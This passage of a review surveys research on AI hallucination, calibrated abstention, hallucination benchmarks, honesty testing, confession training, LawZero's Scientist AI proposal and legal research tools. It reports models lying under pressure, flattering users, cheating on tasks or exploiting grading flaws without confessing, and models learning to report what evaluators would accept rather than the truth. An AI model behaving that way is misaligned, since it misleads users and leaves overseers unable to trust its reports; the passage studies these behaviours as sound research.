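Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used the same rule to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters. They picked a random threshold t for each training question, stated it in the prompt, and gave rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The model learned to abstain more, but it abstained about equally often at every threshold, even at zero, where a wrong answer carried no penalty.

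They had more success when the model stated its confidence p along with each answer. An ordinary program then compares p with the user's threshold and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if p is lower. To train the model for all thresholds at once, Wu and colleagues averaged a rescaled version of the reward over every threshold from 0 to 1. The average works out as

reward = 2p − p² for a right answer, and −p² for a wrong one.

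If a model states confidence p in an answer that has probability q of being right, its expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right. If it overstates that chance, it loses more reward on wrong answers, on average, than it gains on right ones.

The model was trained on mathematics problems and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. The main measure is how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when the model can abstain, averaged over all abstention thresholds and expressed as a logarithm. One version of the small model scored 0.806, which means that abstaining multiplied its ratio by about 2.2 on average. GPT-5, which had no such training and stated its confidence on request, scored 0.207, a factor of about 1.2.

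The small model is still less reliable than GPT-5. Without abstaining, it solved 38.5% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 68%. Even after the improvement, it gave about 1.4 right answers for each wrong one, compared with about 2.6 for GPT-5. The result shows that a model can learn to separate its good answers from its bad ones without getting better at the task.

Some of this ability carried over to a different subject. A version trained only on mathematics answered about 6% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly, but the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46 after. Wu and colleagues note that this is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap. It is still so large that a user who relied on the stated confidence would have trusted many false answers.

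The same approach can flag individual steps in a solution. The training data show only whether the final answer is right, so the method has to combine the confidence in each step into one figure. If it multiplies them, ten steps at 80% each give an overall confidence of 11%, which may be about right for the answer, but 80% is too high for the faulty step. Using the lowest confidence instead pushes the model to give its weakest step a low figure, and this version was better at identifying wrong steps.

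### Making one model follow any target

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why the original method failed. For that method, Wu and colleagues used a training algorithm in which the model produces several responses to each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

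If half the responses in a group are wrong and half are "I don't know", a penalty of 3 gives rewards of −3 and 0. Their average is −1.5 and their standard deviation is 1.5, so the algorithm, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, turns them into −1 and 1. A penalty of 9 gives rewards of −9 and 0, which also become −1 and 1, so the division removes the difference between the two thresholds. Most groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome, so the model received almost no information about how much caution each threshold required.

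He and colleagues removed the division. Large penalties could then overwhelm the rest of the training, so they multiplied all the rewards for a given target by a factor that is smaller for higher targets, which leaves the break-even point unchanged. For a target of 0.9, a right answer eventually scores 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9, instead of 1 and −9. They phased the factor in because the model barely learned to tell the targets apart when they applied it in full from the start.

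Across eight tests, when the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way declined about 49% of questions, up from 19%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

Results also differed sharply between subjects, which the average does not show. He and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. A model that answered at every target and was always wrong would have a shortfall of 0.45. On school-level mathematics problems, the shortfall was zero. On SimpleQA it was 0.381, hardly better than the 0.389 of a model trained only to get answers right, and a version with 30 billion parameters did little better. On a score that counts abstaining as zero, both versions scored below zero on SimpleQA, which is worse than a program that never answered.

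He and colleagues suggest that errors on factual tests mostly come from missing knowledge, so the method has less to work with. That is discouraging for honesty, because a model should be able to report when it lacks knowledge. They also state that the link between the reward and the target describes ideal behaviour and is not "an empirical guarantee". A trained model may not follow the rule perfectly, and its internal estimate of q may be wrong.

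### Training a model to question its own answer

*Do I Really Know?* by Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trains models without a reward, by having them imitate worked examples of self-checking. In each example, the model first answers a trivia question. It then gets a related question, such as a rephrasing or a question about a logical consequence of the answer, and responds without seeing its first answer. It then answers the original question again with this exchange in view. The example ends with the answer if the two answers to the original question agree, and with an abstention if they conflict. After training, the model produces the whole sequence by itself.

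These examples contain false answers, which a model might learn if it imitated the examples in full. Altinisik and colleagues therefore left the false answers in the text but excluded them from the training loss, so the model learns how to react to a false answer without learning to produce it.

Across several families of models, the method reduced hallucinations by 9.7–53.3%, while recall (the share of known answers that the model still gives) fell by only 0.4–5.7%. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, went from 63.5% right and 21.4% wrong on trivia questions to 62.3% right and 12.4% wrong. An older method, which trains a model to decline the questions it previously got wrong, lowered wrong answers to 11.4% but also lowered right answers to 54.3%.

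This kind of self-check detects answers that change when the question is reworded. A model that has learned a misprinted birthday from many sources will give the same wrong date every time and pass the check.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared training the answering model with adding a separate selector that shows or withholds its answers. Both approaches used Qwen3-14B. The selector was a copy of the model with a small trained add-on, and it received only the question and the proposed answer. On trivia questions, a simpler filter based on the original model's confidence released answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong.

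Training the answering model by reward produced no consistent improvement. This may be weak evidence about what a large developer could achieve, since each run used only 504 questions and a single processor. The selector learned which answers to trust on one kind of trivia, but that skill did not transfer well enough to be useful. On a second set of factual questions, it beat the simpler filter but still scored worse than a program that always abstains.

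### How often released models give false answers

The experiments above mostly used small models. For commercial models, the most informative public figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A model gains a point for each right answer and loses one for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Artificial Analysis reported in its announcement of the test, also titled *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

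A revised version from October 2026 dropped questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test has 3,000 questions, and models get one attempt at each, without tools. The hallucination rate also counts for 5% of the company's overall ranking of models, and accuracy on the same test counts for 10%. At least one prominent ranking has thus started to do what Kalai and colleagues asked for.

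People often misread the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted).

The rate is the share of false answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Two models that each give 9 false answers to 100 questions can therefore have very different rates. A model that also gives 90 right answers and abstains once has a rate of 90%, while one that gives 10 right answers and abstains 81 times has a rate of 10%.

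In mid-2026, leading models differed widely on this measure. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a personal blog post, quotes rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The post attributes the high rates to model size, but a comparison of five models from four companies can't separate the effect of size from that of training. At about the same time, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis's table, with 57% of answers correct. It therefore failed to answer 43 questions in every 100 correctly, and at a rate of 86% it gave false answers to about 37 of those 43.

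By November 2026, the lowest hallucination rates were far lower. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's model had the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, at most 55 in 100 here, so the model gave at most about 2.3 false answers per 100 questions. The article mistakenly treats 4.2% as a share of all questions. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of the older questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%. That comes to about 40 false answers per 100 questions.

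| Model | Right answers per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | False answers per 100 questions | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (older questions) | 54 | 88% | about 40 | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 (older questions) | 57 | 86% | about 37 | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | about 57% | about 12 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | at least 45 | 4.2% | at most 2.3 | at most 5% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, ignoring partial answers. For Claude Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis gives an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, and the difference of 12 is the number of false answers per 100 questions.

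Claude Fable 5.2 leaves about nine questions in 100 without a definite answer, while Gemini 4 Carbon leaves more than half if it is near the 45% mark. Which model is better depends on how much a false answer harms the user. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score of any model under the test's penalty of 1 point per false answer. With a penalty of 9 points, it would score about −29 per 100 questions, while Gemini 4 Carbon would score at least 24.

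A low rate also doesn't require much knowledge. In an earlier set of results, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A program that always outputs "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. A model's rate can even get worse when it learns more. If the next version of Claude Fable learned the answers to the nine questions its predecessor did not answer, and nothing else changed, its rate would rise from 57% to 100%, although it would give no more false answers than before.

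### From a rate to the next question

These figures are reasonably precise as averages. If Gemini 4 Carbon got 45% of the 3,000 questions right, its rate is calculated from the other 1,650, and chance could shift it by about one percentage point either way. Across 86 models, average scores on the published and unpublished questions differed by only 0.2 points, so the models are unlikely to have done well by memorising the published ones.

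A user can't tell from an average which answers are false. Up to one in 20 of Gemini 4 Carbon's definite answers on this test was wrong, and a wrong answer can look just like the others. The average also may not hold for other kinds of questions, as Terven and colleagues found when they switched to another set of trivia.

Some statistical methods provide a limited guarantee that reward training alone does not. Conformal abstention, which Terven and colleagues mention, uses a sample of questions with known answers to set the threshold for when a model abstains. It can keep the probability of releasing a wrong answer below a chosen level, provided that later questions resemble the sample in the required statistical sense. This limit applies to the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, including those the model declines to answer in the total. The error rate among the answers it releases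 can therefore be higher, and no particular answer is certain to be right.

A single attempt per question also can't show whether a model is consistent. Humanity's First Exam (Google DeepMind, December 2026) tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. This is hard because small error rates add up. A model that gets an easy question right 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of getting it right ten times in a row, and a 37% chance of doing so 100 times in a row. For someone who uses a chatbot all day, rare failures on easy questions may matter more than the chatbot's score on hard ones.

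### Ignorance and lying

A model that invents fewer facts can still be dishonest in other ways. A Stanford study found that fabricated references had nearly disappeared but flattery had increased. A model can flatter someone about a bad business plan even though it would list the plan's faults if a stranger asked. Penalizing wrong guesses on factual questions does little to reduce flattery, because the model already has the information it needs.

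Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed *The MASK Benchmark* to measure honesty separately from accuracy. For each item, they first give the model a prompt that pressures it to state a particular falsehood, for example by assigning it the role of a company's spokesperson and asking about a scandal. They then ask about the same fact in neutral prompts and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. If the statement made under pressure contradicts that belief, they count it as a lie. If the two agree but are both wrong, they count it as an honest mistake, which lowers the model's accuracy score but not its honesty score.

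On this test, larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, lied in more than 40% of cases. The test deliberately pressures models to lie, so these figures don't show how often a chatbot lies in ordinary use. Some prompts also assign a role, and people may disagree about whether a model playing a dishonest spokesperson is lying or following instructions, but the resulting press statement misleads its readers either way.

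The method assumes that a model's neutral answers show what it believes. A model that gave the same convenient falsehood with and without pressure would look honest but mistaken. Evans and colleagues called this loophole strategic delusion, and a test that relies only on a model's answers can't close it.

### Rewarding a separate confession

One reason a model may hide its faults is that training rewards answers that look good. A grader who can't detect an invented source or a skipped instruction will reward the answer anyway, but will reward it less if the model points out the fault. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI's Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to remove this conflict between reward and honesty by giving the model a second output with its own reward.

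The model answers as usual, then writes a confession in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and reports any doubts. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a programming task is rewarded for admitting it without losing any reward for its answer.

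The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing facts, ignoring instructions or exploiting a flaw in how a task was marked. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all test cases. Because that total includes cases in which the model behaved well, the share of misbehaviour that went unreported was higher.

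A confession doesn't prevent the fault it reports. The user still receives the invented fact, and someone or something has to read the confession and act on it. The method also works poorly for honest mistakes. If nothing in the model's computation marks a birthday as a guess, the confession will present it as fact, as the answer did. Another model judges whether each confession is honest, so training can reward a false confession if the judge doesn't recognise it as false.

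## Scientist AI, a proposed honest predictor inside a larger system

Scientist AI is a proposed design built around a predictor, a neural network that would take a statement and return the probability that it is true. No judge would reward the network for its answers. Ordinary code around the predictor would decide whether to release the probability. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award in computing, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal to develop the design.

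Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give the fullest account of the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Their main concern is safety. They argue that language models acquire goals nobody chose, partly by imitating people in pretraining and partly by seeking approval in post-training, and that such goals can lead a model to deceive. They want an honest predictor because they think honesty would also make it safe.

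### Recording who said what

Ordinary pretraining treats a misprint and a correct date alike, as text to imitate. The Scientist AI pipeline would first rewrite the training data so that every record is true. Suppose a newspaper obituary gives Mia Holdner's birthday as 11 April and her school register gives 1 April. At least one of them is wrong, but both of these records are true:

- The newspaper obituary stated that Mia Holdner was born on 11 April.
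- The school register stated that Mia Holdner was born on 1 April.

Bengio and colleagues call such records communication acts. Each one includes details such as the source and the date. Text that makes no claim fits the same format, so "Hello!" becomes a record that a particular person said hello.

A second format, factual syntax, is for direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proved statements. It is also for hypotheses whose truth the predictor has to estimate, such as "Mia Holdner was born on 1 April". Statisticians call an unobserved quantity like this a latent variable.

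The two formats let a user ask separately what a newspaper would print about her birthday and whether she was born on 1 April. A base model can answer only the first kind of question, because it has learned only what people write.

### Choosing the ground truth

Someone has to decide which statements to enter as facts, and the published examples don't all fit the rule. Bengio and colleagues list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, although it is neither a single measurement nor a mathematical proof. Elsewhere, they treat published scientific theories as communication acts, so the predictor doesn't have to accept the current consensus. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, an introduction for general readers, gives the statement that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer as an example of a factual statement.

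Both statements are true, but a pipeline that admits well-supported conclusions could also admit a medical consensus that later proves wrong. The predictor could not correct this error because it treats every record in its dataset as certain. Measurements pose a similar problem, since most reach a dataset through someone's report. For example, a table of temperatures on a website is, strictly speaking, a communication act by whoever published it.

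A strict rule would keep out more errors but leave very few verified facts about history, psychology or people's birthdays. The design therefore depends on the predictor learning to judge truth in subjects where it has almost no confirmed examples.

### Estimating whether a claim is true

The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement after taking all the data into account:

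P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement in question, x is any context the user supplies, and D_n is the dataset of n records. P_0 is the prior, which gives the probabilities before any data are observed. Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior that favours explanations with short descriptions.

Suppose the prior for Mia Holdner's birthday makes all 365 dates equally likely. Suppose also that the newspaper gets 90% of birthdays right and the register 99%, that their mistakes are independent, and that all wrong dates are equally likely. The register gives 1 April and the newspaper gives 11 April. If she was born on 1 April, the probability of getting those two reports is 0.99 × 0.1/364. That is 11 times the probability if she was born on 11 April, which is 0.9 × 0.01/364. After allowing for the chance that both sources are wrong, the posterior is about 91% for 1 April, 8% for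 11 April and 1% for all other dates together.

Suppose a website also gives 11 April. If its author copied the obituary, the website adds no information, and the probability stays at 8%. If the author found the date independently and is as reliable as the newspaper, the probability rises to about 99.7%, because two separate mistakes would rarely produce the same wrong date. A good predictor therefore has to estimate how the sources came to agree. This could be an advantage over the self-checks described earlier, which a widely copied misprint would pass. Bengio made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. Even if many people said the Earth was flat, the best explanation could be that they belonged to a group with a shared false belief.

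A second trained model, the Explainer, would propose explanations such as copying. The predictor would estimate how likely each one is and use those probabilities to weight the average of its predictions. If it gives a 95% probability that the website copied the obituary, the probability of 11 April is about 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 99.7%, or 13%.

When a training record contains a claim, the Explainer must include among the possible explanations that the claim is true. For example, to explain why an obituary gives a woman's birth date as 11 April, the predictor has to estimate whether she was born on that date. This trains it to judge whether claims are true even where the dataset contains no verified answers.

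Nobody can calculate the exact posterior, P_n, for everything that language can express, so the predictor produces an approximation, Q(y | x). Bengio and colleagues require a training penalty, J, that is zero only when Q equals P_n for every question. They prove that, with enough training, the predictor will almost never be confident in a statement whose posterior probability isn't high, for example by giving it more than 95% when the posterior is below 90%. But their proof relies on the assumption that Q converges to P_n on nearly all the questions users ask, from which the conclusion follows almost immediately. They also give no figure for how much training would be enough.

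### Honest but fallible

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Its answer should depend only on the prior, the data and the type of model, and never on the answer's possible effects. Such a predictor can still be wrong. If the misprinted obituary were the only record about Mia Holdner, an exact predictor would give 11 April a probability of 90%.

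This differs from corpus-bound honesty because the documents don't imply that she was born on 1 April, and the figure of 91% depends on the prior and on the estimated reliability of each source. Outer code could bring the system closer to corpus-bound honesty by asserting only statements with a probability above, say, 99%, denying those below 1%, and answering "unknown" to the rest. The system would then answer "unknown" about her birthday until better evidence turned up.

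In the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that a system of this kind might withhold things it could have worked out, but users could trust its confident answers. This holds only in the limit of ever more data and computing power. Many important questions, such as whether an action will cause harm, have no certain answer in advance. For these, Bengio suggested asking whether the posterior probability lies within a range, such as 90% to 95%. The data and the prior settle that question even though whether the harm will happen remains uncertain.

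More computing power helps Q approximate P_n more closely, but doesn't make P_n more accurate. If the records are misleading, a better predictor will reproduce the misleading conclusion more exactly. To improve P_n, the developers need new data that reveal more about how the world works and a prior that doesn't rule out the correct explanation.

### Deciding whether to release the number

Before releasing an answer, the outer code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, uses the predictor as a guardrail. It asks for the probability of a specified harm, H, if the answer goes out, and for the probability of the same harm if it doesn't. The code withholds the answer if

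logit Q(H | answer released) − logit Q(H | answer withheld) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold set by the designers and logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. For Mia Holdner's birthday, the two probabilities would normally be almost equal, so the code would release the 91%.

LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, and it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to the specified harm. If the risk without an answer were 10%, releasing the figure would raise the odds of harm from 1:9 to 3:7, an increase of about 1.35 in log odds. With a threshold of 1 for this increase, the code would output "noprediction" instead of 55%.

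"Noprediction" therefore means that the system predicts the answer would do harm, not that it lacks the information to answer. The predictor itself gives a probability for every question, even when it knows little. If it has no record of someone's birthday, for example, it gives each date a probability of 1 in 365. The share of questions left without a usable answer depends on how many the guardrail blocks and how much certainty the user demands, and Bengio and colleagues estimate neither.

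### Keeping consequences out of training

A forecast can influence the event it predicts. LawZero imagines a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then makes this happen by playing badly for the team. If developers rewarded a predictor for its accuracy after release, it could similarly learn to give answers that make the world easier to predict.

Bengio and colleagues therefore require that training never reward the consequences of an answer. Developers may not train the predictor on users' approval or choose between versions by comparing their errors after release. But they may add later events to a new dataset as ordinary records and train a new predictor on it. The predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers, as it must for the guardrail to work.

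The formal version of this rule uses symmetry. If all possible futures are rearranged in a way that leaves the past and every prior probability unchanged, training must treat any predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike. The exact posterior also has this symmetry, since its answers stay the same after such a rearrangement.

In one of the paper's examples, a marker starts at 0 on a line and moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor with this left-right symmetry can't use its forecasts to pull the marker towards +10 from both sides, because in the mirror image it would have to pull towards −10. But it could still pull the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image. How much the symmetry protects against such steering depends on how many symmetries like it the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse.

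### What the safety theorem bounds

A predictor could pass through dangerous stages during training before it gets close to the posterior. The paper's main theorem limits the chance of this:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than an allowed amount, compared with releasing no answers. R and C are defined using narrow bands of predictors with similar training penalties. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

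The proof only averages over the bands, so its result is reassuring only if R and C are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to miss 100 dangerous messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 mistakes would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

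They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But mistakes in a neural network often have a common cause. A predictor that wrongly treats one type of flattering message as harmless might miss most of the 10,000 because of that single flaw. The share of dangerous predictors could then be much closer to 1% than to 10^−20,000.

For C, Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in training steers it towards dangerous predictors, so it could concentrate on them only by accident. But the theorem requires only that C be finite, and if C were as large as 1/R, the bound would be 100% and guarantee nothing. Nobody can compute C or R directly. Testers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none would not prove it. Random networks also almost never achieve a low penalty, so sampling them would reveal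 little about the low-penalty bands, which matter most.

The theorem also doesn't limit how many false answers the predictor gives. A predictor could get every birthday wrong without being dangerous in this sense. Nor does the theorem cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse correct answers. It defines danger using the posterior, so a real hazard that the data don't reveal would not count. Users would also have to assume that the exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail.

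### Learning what evaluators would accept

The main objection is that training may produce a model that reports what evaluators believe instead of what it has learned. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. It arises when developers want honest answers about something the model has learned but they can't check.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal result on this problem. It defines an honest answer as the one most probable according to the model's own representation of the world. Ward also co-wrote the Scientist AI paper.

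In one example from Friedl and colleagues, developers train a model to judge whether code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts as labels. Even if every label is right, the model could learn to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude. Both rules get a perfect score in training. When the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, the first rule gives "incorrect" and the second gives "correct". Friedl and colleagues call a model that follows the second rule an evaluation simulator.

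They prove two theorems about such models. The first is that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally under that feedback is an evaluation simulator. For instance, if the engineer always overlooks one type of bug, a model loses reward whenever it reports that type. The second theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training method doesn't favor any one of the models that perform optimally in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model because, as in the code example, both rules lead to the same training results.

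The second theorem rules out certainty but doesn't give a probability. Real training methods are more likely to produce some solutions than others, for example simpler ones, and it is unclear which rule they would produce here. The theorem also covers only methods that judge a model by its behaviour, so developers might do better by examining its internal workings.

Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI. Nobody would reward its predictor for pleasing an evaluator, but the people or programs that decide what to enter as fact would have a similar role. The predictor might learn to estimate whether they would accept a statement rather than whether it is true. The hypotheses it never gets to check are another weak point. "Official records give 1 April" explains the documents about Mia Holdner almost as well as "she was born on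 1 April", so the predictor could use the second sentence to mean the first. When an audience member at the 2025 talk asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio named this kind of drift in meaning, which he had arguments against but couldn't completely rule out.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a shifted meaning would have to fit how the sentence relates to its paraphrases, its translations, related measurements and the statements that contradict it. They expect the true meaning to explain all this more simply, so training should favour it. The Explainer would also have to state its reasons in ordinary language, and the predictor would check each one. The researchers accept that some knowledge might never be put into words, and that they have only partly solved ELK.

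They argue that safety doesn't require a full solution. To cause serious harm, a hidden process would have to show up in the explanations or produce many coordinated errors, which their theorem is supposed to make unlikely. Bengio adds in his talk that a predictor that only withholds knowledge is safe enough if the outer code refuses whenever the predictor is unsure.

That answer is reasonable for a guardrail, because refusing is often safe. It is less convincing as an answer about honesty, because an evaluation simulator, besides withholding knowledge, gives a confident wrong answer wherever the evaluator would be confidently wrong, as with the subtle bug.

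Whether Scientist AI could avoid this depends on the penalty J. If J were zero only when a predictor gave the exact posterior on every question, an evaluation simulator that departed from the posterior on any question would score worse, and training would tend to favor the honest predictor. But developers have to calculate the penalty from the data they have, even for questions whose answers they can't check. Bengio and colleagues state what J must achieve but don't give a complete formula for it.

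### From requirements to a working system

The relabelling step is also only a list of requirements, with no algorithm. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, but they suggest several for anyone who builds a version. A tester could ask about the same claim in both formats to see whether the predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". They could also reword or translate a statement and check that its probability stays the same.

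Before the paper came out, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero still needed to show on a small scale that the method makes models more honest without making them less capable, using either smaller models or existing models with further training. LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems. A later version that could act by itself would need about as much computing power as a leading model, which LawZero can't afford.

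The interviewer suggested a quick first version in which existing language models would label who said what and pick out facts that 99.9% of people would accept. Bengio agreed that the plan was to build a rough early system, but said the mathematical guarantees probably wouldn't apply to it. Such a system would be much easier to build, but it would treat majority opinion as ground truth, and the models selecting that opinion hallucinate.

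A less ambitious proposal avoids judging truth. Developers would label ordinary training text with its author, date and kind, such as news report or textbook, and still train the model to predict the next word. A user could then use the same labels to ask what a medical textbook from 2019 would say about a drug, rather than rely on the model to interpret a loosely worded request correctly.

The labels would also let developers check the model for consistency. They could train it both to write text from labels and to infer labels from text. If it wrote a passage for the label "2019" and then dated that passage to 1990, at least one of the two answers would be wrong. Developers could also penalize the model for giving different answers to two requests with the same meaning.

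Labels can also introduce errors. If most texts with a named author are academic papers, naming any author might make the model write in an academic style. Developers would have to prevent the model from drawing conclusions from whether a label is present, perhaps by training it to estimate missing labels.

Even with perfect labels, the model would only imitate what a certain kind of source would say, so it would still make up birthdays, as other base models do.

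## Legal research tools that answer from retrieved documents

A model that can look up a document when someone asks a question doesn't have to guess what such a document would say. Lawyers have had commercial tools that do this since late 2023. Law is a demanding test of how reliable retrieval makes a system, because publishers keep large collections of court decisions, lawyers have to support what they tell a court with citations, and their opponents have good reason to check them.

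In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three leading tools and found that between 17% and 33% of the responses contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what the tool had written. The companies that sell these tools had made strong claims for them, and the paper quotes LexisNexis as advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

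### From a question to a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the documents into passages and indexes them. It often turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the program converts it in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and may add results from an ordinary keyword search. It filters these results and puts the best passages into the model's prompt along with the question. The model then writes an answer as it would for any other prompt. Either the model includes citations as it writes, or another program adds them afterwards.

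Each step can add its own kind of error. The examples below come from Magesh and colleagues' study of LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

| Step | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing documents | The collection includes rules that are no longer law | Lexis+ AI presented the rule in a case called *Arturo D.* as valid and cited the decision that overruled it |
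| Finding passages | The search returns the wrong subject | Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, Lexis+ AI used a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated term |
| Giving passages to the model | An extract may leave out the part that matters | Asked about a bankruptcy deadline, Lexis+ AI described a case on tax court deadlines, possibly because its extract lacked key information |
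| Writing the answer | The model misreads a passage | Westlaw's tool presented an announcement by the maker of the game Second Life as a ruling by the court |
| Writing the answer | The model invents a source | Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist |
| Attaching citations | A real source doesn't support the sentence | Asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided |

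Searching is especially hard in law because a user's words may not reveal the legal issue. One test question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI, a second tool on the Westlaw platform, retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was about negligence, so the tool needed to do some legal analysis before it could find the right documents.

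Fabricated cases can also get into the collection when a judge's decision repeats citations that a lawyer made up. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases mark these fabricated cases.

### Faithful to the source but false

A legal research tool's answer is faithful if it agrees with the passage it came from, and true if it agrees with the law in force. Lexis+ AI gave a faithful but false answer when Magesh and colleagues asked it about abortion restrictions. It stated the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a real, later case that accurately describes the standard. No court had overturned that later case, and LexisNexis's citator (a service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case) gave it a positive mark.

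Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it agrees with the documents the model received, even if they were the wrong documents. Magesh and colleagues use a stricter legal sense, in which citing a case from the wrong jurisdiction doesn't count as grounding. An answer can be true but badly grounded if the model gives the right rule and cites an unrelated case for it.

A tool that reports its documents faithfully can still get the law wrong, because court decisions record the losing side's arguments and state rules that later courts reject. Scientist AI's pipeline would deal with this by storing who said what and when. If a retrieval tool supplies only plain extracts, the model has to work out who is speaking and whether the statement still holds. The same problem occurs outside law. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a test by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found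 chatbots giving outdated rules as current, and the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

### How small failures add up

Suppose a tool finds the right passage for 95% of questions, the model reports its passage faithfully 97% of the time, and the passage is right about current law 98% of the time. If the three kinds of failure are independent, the share of answers that are right through the whole chain is

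0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.903, or about 90%.

The result doesn't depend much on independence. If the failures never coincide, they affect 5% + 3% + 2% = 10% of answers, which leaves 90%. If they coincide as much as possible, 95% of answers are right. (An answer can also be right by luck after a failed search, which this calculation ignores.)

A perfectly faithful model would raise the figure only to about 93%, because the search and the sources would still fail as often as before. It would help more if the tool instead recognised every failed search and declined to answer. It would then answer 95% of the questions and get about 95% of those right. A 90% success rate is low for legal work, where one document may depend on many answers. The chance that ten independent answers are all right is 0.903¹⁰, or about 36%.

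### The first independent test

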